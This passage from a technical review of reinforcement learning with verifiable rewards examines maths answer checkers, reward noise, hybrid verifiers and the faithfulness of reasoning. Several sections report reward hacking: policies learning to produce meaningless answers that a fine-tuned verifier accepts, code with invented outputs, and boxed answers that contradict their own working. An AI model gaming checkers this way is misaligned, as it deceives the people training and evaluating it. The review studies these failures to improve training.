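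Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *R1-V*, tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*. The three tasks were to judge whether a banner's message is positive or negative, to identify aircraft among 100 types, and to answer questions about spatial relations and movement. The team tested every model with and without reasoning.

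| Training and way of answering | Banners | Aircraft | Spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct | 80.7 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
| None, with reasoning | 80.1 | 47.6 | 49.8 |
| SFT, direct | 90.7 | 75.9 | 58.2 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 90.2 | 75.8 | 59.6 |
| RL, direct | 97.2 | 63.6 | 61.0 |
| RL, with reasoning | 97.8 | 83.3 | 62.2 |

Reasoning hurt performance before training but improved it after RL, by nearly 20 points on aircraft and by about one point on the other two tasks. However, Chen and colleagues trained the RL model only with reasoning and switched it off at test time to get direct answers, which the model had not practiced giving. The 20-point gap therefore measures how much the model had come to depend on reasoning. It doesn't show whether training without reasoning would have produced a worse classifier.

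Their second experiment comes closer to the question. They added a reward for longer responses,

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L − 100))),

where L is the length of the response. It rises from 0.007 at a length of 95 to 0.993 at 105, so in practice it pays for passing 100 and for nothing beyond that. With this reward, accuracy fell on aircraft and rose on the spatial questions. That agrees with the LISA-Grounding results at least in direction, since finding "the goalkeeper" takes an inference that finding "the player on the left" does not. A direct test would train one model both ways on such a task, which neither Shen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did.

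Some developers no longer ask models to reason in plain recognition tasks. Park and colleagues trained their species models to answer directly, citing *Perception-R1* and a second study that found equal or better results without reasoning. Direct answers are also much shorter, so every rollout takes less compute.

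## What mathematics checkers wrongly reject and accept (from May 2025)

Mathematics rewards use a simple formula, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The hard part is deciding whether the model's answer is equivalent to the gold answer, whereas the problems with box rewards came mostly from the scoring formula. DeepSeek preferred rules to learned judges when training R1 because rules are harder for the model to exploit, and many projects followed with off-the-shelf checkers. In 2025, researchers began to measure how often those checkers are wrong and how their mistakes affect training.

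### From a response to a verdict

Math-Verify, an open-source library from the AI platform Hugging Face, is one of the most widely used checkers. Like competing checkers, it works in roughly four steps, and an error at any step can make it reject a correct answer.

A mathematics checker first has to find the answer in the response. If it looks only inside the box that the prompt asks for, a response that ends "The answer is 12" without a box gets 0, even if 12 is correct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

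Next, the checker removes spaces, dollar signs and other formatting from the answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested two configurations of Math-Verify, and both rejected the fraction 1/2 in LaTeX when a period followed it.

The third step is to parse the LaTeX into an expression that algebra software can handle. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives an example that went wrong. The question asks how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross inside it, if no three meet at the same point. The gold label is C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, a common notation for the number of ways to choose 4 corners out of n. The model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same number. A parser that doesn't know the notation may read the label as a variable raised to the fourth power.

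Finally, the checker compares the two expressions, first as text, then as numbers within some tolerance, then by testing whether algebra can turn one into the other. In another example from Huang and colleagues, the gold label for an angle is π/4 and the model answers 45°. As plain numbers these are 0.785 and 45, so the checker rejects a correct answer. A programmer can fix the period error quickly, but the angle error is harder to fix because the rule doesn't take the question as input and so can't use it to identify the answer as an angle.

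### How many correct answers get lost

To measure such errors, Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths, 2,000 for each of four sets of training problems. GPT-4o labeled each response as matching the gold label or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. All three rule-based checkers had precision of about 99% or higher on every problem set, but their recall was lower. The table shows their recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model.

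| Recall | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's checker | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The paper's main figure, that rules reject 14% of correct answers, is the average of the top row. That row shows the checker from the training toolkit verl, which mostly compares strings. Math-Verify rejects about 7% of correct answers on average and 12% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set for all three checkers.

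Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the two models that write long reasoning and was higher on the two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems, whose answers are the hardest to compare. On this account, recall falls because more of the correct answers come from questions the checker handles badly, not because it gets worse at any given question. For the same reason, recall would fall as a policy improves during training.

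*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher false-negative rate, over 38%, but this is a share of the responses that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. The abstract wrongly calls it a share of all model-generated responses. The researchers sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math and kept the 226,000 that had a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier marked wrong. Two language models rechecked them and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of these themselves and disagreed with the models on one.

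Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If nearly all had a boxed answer and the accepted ones were correct, about 860,000 responses were correct, and the checker rejected 87,000 of them, or 10%. This rough estimate agrees with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured. The 38.5% figure is still useful for deciding whether to recheck rejected answers.

The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the label or the response, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as writing an interval instead of an inequality.

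### Rewriting the gold label

Xin tested checkers without any model responses. She rewrote each of 4,990 gold answers in ways that keep its meaning, for example by adding a space or using a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, so nobody has to judge the cases. Other rewrites changed the meaning, for example by adding 1. Across 43 kinds of rewrite, four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts. The last column leaves out 2,000 gold answers that Xin made up to cover rare forms such as sets.

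| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without made-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer descended from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Reference program (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (default) | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Xin calls the share of accepted rewrites self-validation and found that it ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report.

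The ranking is less certain. Xin says that the checkers got identical inputs, but she scored each one only on the forms it is said to handle, so the percentages come from different sets of rewrites. Without the made-up answers, the top two swap places. A text normalizer also came first here, which is odd because the string matcher in the study by Huang and colleagues came last. The two are different programs, and they were tested differently. Many of Xin's rewrites change only how an answer is written, and a normalizer removes such differences, whereas a model's answer can differ from the label in deeper ways.

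The second finding is that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting, whereas earlier accounts had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Stray characters are easy to remove, but the 93.0% partly reflects the test, where half of the rewrites (15,704 of 31,266) changed whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals, so it was about equally bad at both. Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain the different kinds of rewrite in equal proportions.

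Her third finding is a false positive. The reference program accepts a number if its relative error is at most 0.0001:

|answer − gold label| / |gold label| ≤ 0.0001

If the gold label is 10,000 and the model answers 10,001, the relative error is exactly 0.0001, and the wrong answer passes. If the label is 9,999 and the model answers 10,000, the relative error is slightly larger, and the answer fails. For a label of one million, any answer within 100 passes. The program therefore accepted none of the off-by-one answers for labels below 10,000 and all 206 for labels of 10,000 or more, which averages to 16% overall.

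A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements, but a count of 10,001 is wrong if the true count is 10,000. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. Even the faulty checker doesn't make this error on contests such as AIME, whose answers stop at 999.

### What errors do to the training signal

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel. It rejects a correct answer with probability FN and accepts a wrong one with probability FP. If the policy's true accuracy is p, correct answers contribute p(1 − FN) to the expected reward and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)FP. The sum simplifies to:

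expected reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × p

With FN = 0.22 and FP = 0.02, for example, a policy that improves from 25% to 75% accuracy sees its expected reward rise from 0.21 to 0.59. The reward rises by 0.38 rather than 0.50 because the accuracy gain is multiplied by 1 − FP − FN, which is 0.76 here. If this factor is 0, the expected reward does not depend on correctness, and if it is negative, training favors wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had an FN of 10.4% and no false positives, for a factor of 0.90. A language model verifier had an FN of 16.2% and an FP of 33.6%, for a factor of 0.50.

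*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that in training without a KL penalty, noise slows learning without changing where it ends, as long as the factor is positive. But in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small models trained on GSM8K with artificial noise stayed behind even with far more compute. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that noise lowers final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty. The noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the policy settles closer to its starting point.

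Wrong rejections remove the training signal mainly from hard questions, where correct answers are rare, and average recall doesn't show this. Suppose recall is 0.78, as for verl's checker on Skywork-OR1, and one rollout in a group of eight is correct. The checker rejects that rollout with probability 22%, in which case all eight rewards are 0 and the group gives no signal. If two rollouts are correct and the errors are independent, the probability of rejecting both is 0.22² = 4.8%.

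Easy questions have the opposite problem. If all eight rollouts are correct, the group should not change the policy, but the checker accepts all eight only 0.78⁸ = 14% of the time. In the other 86%, it almost always accepts some and rejects others, and GRPO pushes the policy away from the correct answers that were rejected. A single rejected rollout among eight gets an advantage of −2.65.

Xu and colleagues observed the first effect in training. Early in a run on 5,000 hard problems, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for about half of the problems. When language models rechecked the same rollouts, that share fell to 35%.

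### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The *backward* correction replaces the observed reward r with a value that equals the true reward on average:

corrected reward = (r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.98/0.76 = 1.289 and a rejected one gets −0.02/0.76 = −0.026. The average reward is then 0.78 × 1.289 − 0.22 × 0.026 = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

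The *forward* correction reweights each rollout so that the average update points in the right direction, and it needs only FN. Accepted rollouts get a weight of FN and rejected ones get FN − 1, which are 0.22 and −0.78 in the example. Correct rollouts then average 0.78 × 0.22 − 0.22 × 0.78 = 0, while wrong ones average −0.76. Training therefore lowers the probability of only the wrong answers, and the correct answers gain what the wrong ones lose.

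El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the backward correction has no effect in standard GRPO. The correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO cancels both steps when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Their version instead divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise. They tested it with learned reward models as verifiers, after measuring the error rates on a labeled fifth of GSM8K. One of these models, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. With Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in their tests with real reward models.

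That gain may come simply from larger advantages. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean already removes FP, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − FP − FN), here 1.7. A higher learning rate with a lower KL weight would do the same without any estimate of the error rates. Developers can use the correction to work out how much to change these settings, but not to identify which answers the checker misjudged.

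Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate for the forward correction during training by sending some rejected answers to a small language model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when errors depended on an answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

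### Errors with a pattern

The noise model assumes that errors occur at random. But a real checker that rejects "45°" once will reject it every time, and rollouts for one question often give the answer in the same form. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of rollouts in a group, though some of that may come from the question's difficulty. With that correlation, the probability that the checker rejects both of two correct rollouts rises from 4.8% to about 14%. And if the checker can't parse the gold label itself, the question may never give a useful signal, however often the model trains on it.

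Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much patterns in a checker's errors matter. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a perfect checker is easy to write, and introduced specific kinds of errors into the checker. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| What the broken checker does | Effect on true accuracy |
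|---|---|
| Gives the wrong verdict at random, at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in one common LaTeX format | Delay |
| Rejects every response in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers within a tolerance of the gold label | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with the word "python" | Collapse |

Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm, even when the rejections followed a strict pattern, because the models learned to avoid the pattern. When the checker rejected answers in English, one model switched to Chinese. Models can adapt this way only if the checker accepts correct answers in some other form. Egashira and colleagues note that if the checker rejects every answer on a subject, training on that subject can at best plateau.

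False positives were worse because the models learned to produce them. By about step 50, the tolerance rule accepted nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rollouts got the same reward and learning stopped. The tolerances were 10% and 100% of the gold label, at least a thousand times looser than the one in Xin's test, where a model benefits from the tolerance only if it solves the problem almost exactly. Halving the accepted range and putting it all on one side of the gold label made the results worse, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, because a one-sided range trains the model to aim too high or too low.

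The words "certainly" and "python" show why a checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to its effect on training. A correct solution can open with "Certainly", so rewarding that word did not undo what the model had learned. Responses with "python" tended to contain code that the model could not run, followed by an invented output, and rewarding them replaced real calculation. Random errors are a poor model of real wrongful rejections, because rejections that follow a pattern can prevent the model from learning from some questions at all. They are also a poor model of wrongful acceptances, which can follow a pattern that the model learns instead of learning to solve the problem.

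### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so one way to reduce their errors is to recheck only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on problems from DeepscaleR or Skywork-OR1. In the hybrid versions, a small language model rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run.

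| Reward | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| With a general reasoning model, 1.5B | 57.3 | – |
| With general-verifier, 1.5B | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| With the team's own fine-tuned verifier, 1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 |

The general reasoning model, which was not trained as a verifier, raised the score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. More than a third of the gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 15.3 to 20.4, equivalent to solving about one and a half more of the 30 problems. This would be weak evidence alone because each setting was run only once, but general-verifier, a published model trained to check answers, also added about two points on each dataset.

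*TinyV* supports the same conclusion. It uses a 1.5B model to recheck answers that Prime Verifier rejects, and *Checking the Checkers* puts the average gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per training step. *TinyV* also reports gains of up to 10% on HardVerify-Math, its own benchmark of problems whose answers are hard to check. The benchmark favors the method by design, but it also covers hard-to-check answers that ordinary benchmarks leave out.

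For the last row of the table, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same reasoning model on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But as part of the reward, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. After about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the policy learned to produce certain answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The training reward jumped, the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The 55.6 in the table is from before the collapse.

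A hybrid checker doesn't prevent this, because it accepts any answer that either of its parts accepts. Math-Verify rejected the meaningless answers, but the hybrid then passed them to its other component, which could wrongly accept them.

Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. Larger verifiers were only somewhat harder to fool. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% of these answers on average, compared with 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of the same size. Verifiers that write out reasoning before their verdict were the easiest to fool, perhaps because the answer under review can steer that reasoning. The xVerify models, which give only a verdict, accepted almost none of the answers. In a training run with the 3B version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, with no collapse. But a run with the untrained reasoning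 model as verifier didn't collapse either, even though that model had failed many of the tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find that model's flaws, so the xVerify run doesn't rule out that a stronger policy could exploit xVerify.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test still matters. Egashira and colleagues cite *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, where more accurate language-model verifiers tended to produce better mathematics policies. But according to *Checking the Checkers*, xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, yet improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

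### Ranking answers within each verdict

A recheck still ends in a 0 or a 1, so groups that are all right or all wrong still teach nothing. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use a learned reward model to rank the answers within each verdict. Their method, HERO, rescales the reward model's scores separately for rejected and accepted rollouts:

rejected: reward between −α and +α

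accepted: reward between 1 − β and 1 + β

In most runs on easily checked problems, α is 0.05, so when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers, the rule determines nearly all of the difference in reward between them. The reward model can't raise a rejected answer above an accepted one.

When the rule rejects every rollout in a group, only the reward model's scores distinguish them. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 produce advantages of the usual size. This is useful if the rule failed to recognize a correct answer, but risky if all the answers are wrong and the reward model merely scores one higher.

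HERO also gives more weight to questions where the reward model's scores vary widely. As written, the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight. Standard GRPO would cancel that weight, as it cancels the backward correction. The weight can matter only if the implementation applies it after normalization or doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to check, or a mix of both. A language model graded the tests whose answers were hard to check. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B scored 48.2 on the easily checked tests and 47.1 on the others.

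| Training problems | Test answers | Rules | Reward model | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

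HERO won every comparison. Tao and colleagues highlight its 9.2-point lead over rule-based checking on tests with hard-to-check answers, when the model was trained on easily checked problems. That figure is a favorable case, since the lead in the same comparison was 2.3 points with a second model, OctoThinker-8B.

The choice of problems mattered as much as the reward. Training on hard-to-check problems with the rule-based reward left the model slightly worse on ordinary tests than before training. With Qwen, all three rewards did better when the training problems were easy to check, even on tests with hard-to-check answers. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that training on easily verified questions led to poor performance on hard-to-verify ones. OctoThinker's results were mixed, with HERO and the reward model doing better on the hard-to-check tests after training on hard-to-check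 problems. For Qwen at least, a developer could have gained more by dropping the hard-to-check problems than by using a better checker for them.

### Why rules remain the default

Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers but accept few wrong ones, and accepting wrong answers does more harm. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment on code that held the factor 1 − FP − FN at 0.3 and varied the mix of errors. Accuracy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. The gap between the two mixes is modest, but those errors were random. When a policy can learn to trigger false positives, as with the fine-tuned verifier, it can lose all its accuracy.

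Rules also need little compute. Xin ran her whole audit on five machines without GPUs, whereas a language model has to read and judge answers at every training step. A rule's mistakes are easier to find and fix, too. Once a programmer makes the checker ignore a final period, it does so for every answer, while Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a verifier on more examples can create new weaknesses.

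Better configuration may even beat a trained verifier. Tao and colleagues ran several checkers on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| verl's basic checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify, as set up in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier (language model) | 49.5% | 6.3% |
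| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model), lowest threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |

The same library accepted 38.6% or 68.4% of the correct answers depending on how the researchers called it, which supports Xin's warning about configuration. In its better setup, it made both kinds of error less often than general-verifier. The reward model accepted most of the correct answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones.

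Huang and colleagues recommend using rules wherever both precision and recall are high, and elsewhere a hybrid that adds a verifier, preferably one that gives only a verdict. By that standard, school and contest problems with short numerical answers need only a well-configured rule. On HardVerify-Math, even the best rule rejected nearly a third of the correct answers, so adding a verifier there is worthwhile as long as someone regularly compares the training reward with an independent judgment.

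## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning (2025 and 2026)

Even a perfect checker scores only the final answer. Answer-based rewards can still train a model to work through many intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve contest problems that take pages of working, although its reward never scored the individual steps. But good and bad working receive the same score when they end in the same answer. How much this matters depends on how often bad working ends in a right answer, and on whether training makes that more common.

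### What a lucky guess teaches

If a policy guesses at random on a question with four options, its average reward is 0.25. In a group of eight rollouts, typically two are right, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before the answer in those two. On AIME, a random guess would be right only one time in a thousand.

Lucky guesses add noise to training but create no lasting preference for bad reasoning, as long as the reasoning has no connection with whether the guess succeeds. In that case, the same sort of reasoning also appears in the six losing rollouts, where GRPO makes it less likely, and the gains and losses cancel out over many groups.

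GRPO produces a lasting preference for a kind of bad reasoning only if that reasoning scores above the group's average. For example, if a policy often makes mistakes when it works through a diagram, it might choose the right option 40% of the time that way, but 55% of the time by picking the most plausible option without looking at the diagram. GRPO would then reinforce the shortcut, and as the policy used it more, it would get less training in working through diagrams.

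### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a different team from the one behind *Perception-R1*, developed two measures of what written reasoning contributes. For *causal importance*, they cut the reasoning off after each token, force the model to answer at once, and compare the probability of its eventual answer at that point, p_k, with the probability after the full reasoning, p_T:

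causal importance = average over all cut points k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. A score near 0 means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason.

To measure *sufficiency*, they delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Vague reasoning fails because GPT-4o-mini needs the question to work out the answer.

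They trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with rule-based scoring. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, a little under half in each case. This shows that answer rewards do not reliably improve these measures, but not that they generally reduce them. Both measures rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

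Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer the same tasks directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were about 5 points less accurate on average than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So on the low-scoring tasks, the models didn't need the reasoning they wrote to reach their answers, and rewarding the answers gave them little incentive to reason better.

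However, neither measure detects mistakes. A model may score low on causal importance because the question is easy. The score also averages over the whole text, so a model that finds its answer halfway through and uses the rest to check it gets about half the score of one that finds it at the end. Sufficiency only requires two answers from GPT-4o-mini to agree, and both could be wrong.

### Answers that contradict their own working

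Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, looked for a cruder fault, a final answer that differs from the conclusion of the reasoning. In their example, the model derives −11, gives 10 as its boxed answer, and earns the full reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with answer rewards on ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning questions, and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. A judge model compared the reasoning's conclusion with the boxed answer.

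Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but correct answers with contradictory reasoning rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of all questions. The share of questions with a correct answer and consistent reasoning therefore barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. That share had peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, so stopping early would have kept much of the improvement. By step 140, 19% of all responses, right or wrong, were self-contradictory, up from 6% at step 60.

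The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In another comparison by Jia and colleagues, a run on the same training data ended with 8.2% of responses inconsistent, and the share of consistent correct answers rose from 47.2% to 49.9%. Their judge also has no access to the images, so when the options appear only in the picture, it may mark a response as contradictory for discussing the right shape and then answering C.

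Reasoning can also become so short that nothing in it could contradict the answer. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 272,600 visual questions, about 42% of them multiple-choice. When asked how many shipments in a plot contained exactly 56 boxes, the model trained with ordinary GRPO wrote only that it needed to look for the number 56, then answered 1 instead of the correct 0.

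Xia and colleagues say that many training questions can be answered without looking carefully at the image, so the model learns shortcuts that fail on harder questions. They support this with examples but don't count the shortcuts. The scores do show that the training achieved little. Accuracy rose from 61.5 to 61.8 on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, and fell from 82.1 to 78.6 on MMBench, a broader test.

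### The case that answer rewards favor good reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a reward can improve reasoning without ever checking it. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. They assume that α is greater than β, which they call the Logic Prior. If a share q of the rollouts in a large group reason correctly, the average advantages work out as:

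correct reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ

incorrect reasoning: −q(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α exceeds β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning has a negative one, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

The formulas also show the effect of guessing. With α = 0.95 and q = 0.2, if the answer is a number that incorrect reasoning reaches only 1% of the time (β = 0.01), correct reasoning gets +1.89 and incorrect reasoning gets −0.47. With four answer options and β = 0.25, these values shrink to +1.15 and −0.29. Multiple choice therefore weakens the incentive for correct reasoning by about 40% but doesn't reverse it.

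Wen and colleagues re-examined the disputed finding that base models overtake their trained versions on pass@k when both get many attempts. Guessing can distort that comparison, since a program that picks random numbers from 0 to 999 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of hitting the answer to an AIME problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues used a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that a judge accepts. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that checks each solution several times.

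They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up in ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another contest, where the base model could already solve the problems given enough tries. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

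In a second experiment, which depends less on the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on reasoning written at different stages of the training run. Later reasoning produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in it. Reasoning from the finished model brought the base model to nearly the same single-attempt accuracy as DAPO-Qwen-32B. This suggests that answer rewards had made the reasoning more useful as training data.

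But the improvement stopped early. After 400 steps the policy answered most training questions correctly almost every time, yet for the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. Groups with only correct answers give no training signal, so the bad reasoning stays.

### Does the assumption hold for options and images?

Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as accurate logic that leads to the right answer, which nearly guarantees that α is high, so the assumption is easy to satisfy on average. But the theorem treats all incorrect reasoning as one class. In the four-option example, the mean reward is 0.39, so a shortcut that finds the right option half the time gets an advantage of about +0.23, even though incorrect reasoning as a whole gets −0.29. If the policy never reasons correctly about a question, GRPO can only favor some shortcuts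 over others.

Jia and colleagues split their results by question type, which allows a rough test. Each figure is a percentage of the questions of that type.

| Questions and training | Correct | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, before training | 51.8 | 2.4 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice, answer reward | 55.8 | 7.0 | 48.8 |
| Open-ended, before training | 38.8 | 0.2 | 38.6 |
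| Open-ended, answer reward | 44.7 | 3.1 | 41.6 |

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 4 points, but consistent correct answers did not increase. On open-ended questions, accuracy rose by 6 points, and half of that gain came from consistent answers. The guessing argument predicts this difference. The typical fault also fits, since the model often calculated one value and then chose a different option, sometimes the nearest one. Choosing the option nearest to a miscalculated value is a good way to guess, and the reward reinforces it.

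Answer options don't fully explain the inconsistency, because it also rose on open-ended questions, from one case to 16 among 510. The judge also had trouble with options shown only in the picture, which may exaggerate the contrast between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

On perception tasks, a model may be able to box a dog equally well whatever it writes first. Good and bad descriptions then succeed equally often, so α equals β, both advantages are 0, and the reward favors neither kind of description. The puzzles with low causal importance seem to be examples of this, as does the finding in *Perception-R1* that models locate objects at least as well without written reasoning. The assumption that good reasoning succeeds more often is safest where Wen and colleagues tested it, because their model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard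 to guess and hard to reach without working.

### Paying a judge to read the reasoning

The most direct remedy is to score the reasoning too. Jia and colleagues compared three ways to score it, adding each score to the answer reward while keeping the data and algorithm the same.

The process reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model that marks each step true or false, and it equals the share of steps marked true. The rubric reward came from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which scores each response from 0 to 1. Its rubric describes fixed levels, such as 1.0 for a clear and sound derivation and 0.5 for a partly valid one with noticeable gaps. For the ranking reward, the same judge reads all the correct responses to a question together and puts them in order, with ties allowed. Each of the K correct responses then gets:

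ranking reward = (number ranked below it + ½ × number tied with it) / (K − 1) − the average of these scores

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last. Their ranking rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding the answer reward of 1 brings their totals to 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the wrong rollouts get 0. Under GRPO, A's advantage is +1.79, B and C get +0.89, and D gets 0. Without the ranking, all four would get +1. D's answer still counts as correct, but training no longer reinforces its reasoning. The ranking also provides a training signal when all eight answers are right, which is where the training run studied by Wen and colleagues got stuck.

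| Reward | Correct | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Answer and process reward | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Answer and rubric | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

The process reward kept inconsistency low but eliminated the gain in accuracy. Jia and colleagues suspect that the step-scoring model performed poorly on responses unlike those it was trained on. Their formula for combining the rewards may also have contributed, because it gives a wrong answer whose steps all pass a reward of 1, the same as a right answer whose steps all fail. The ranking reward avoids this because it excludes wrong answers from the ranking.

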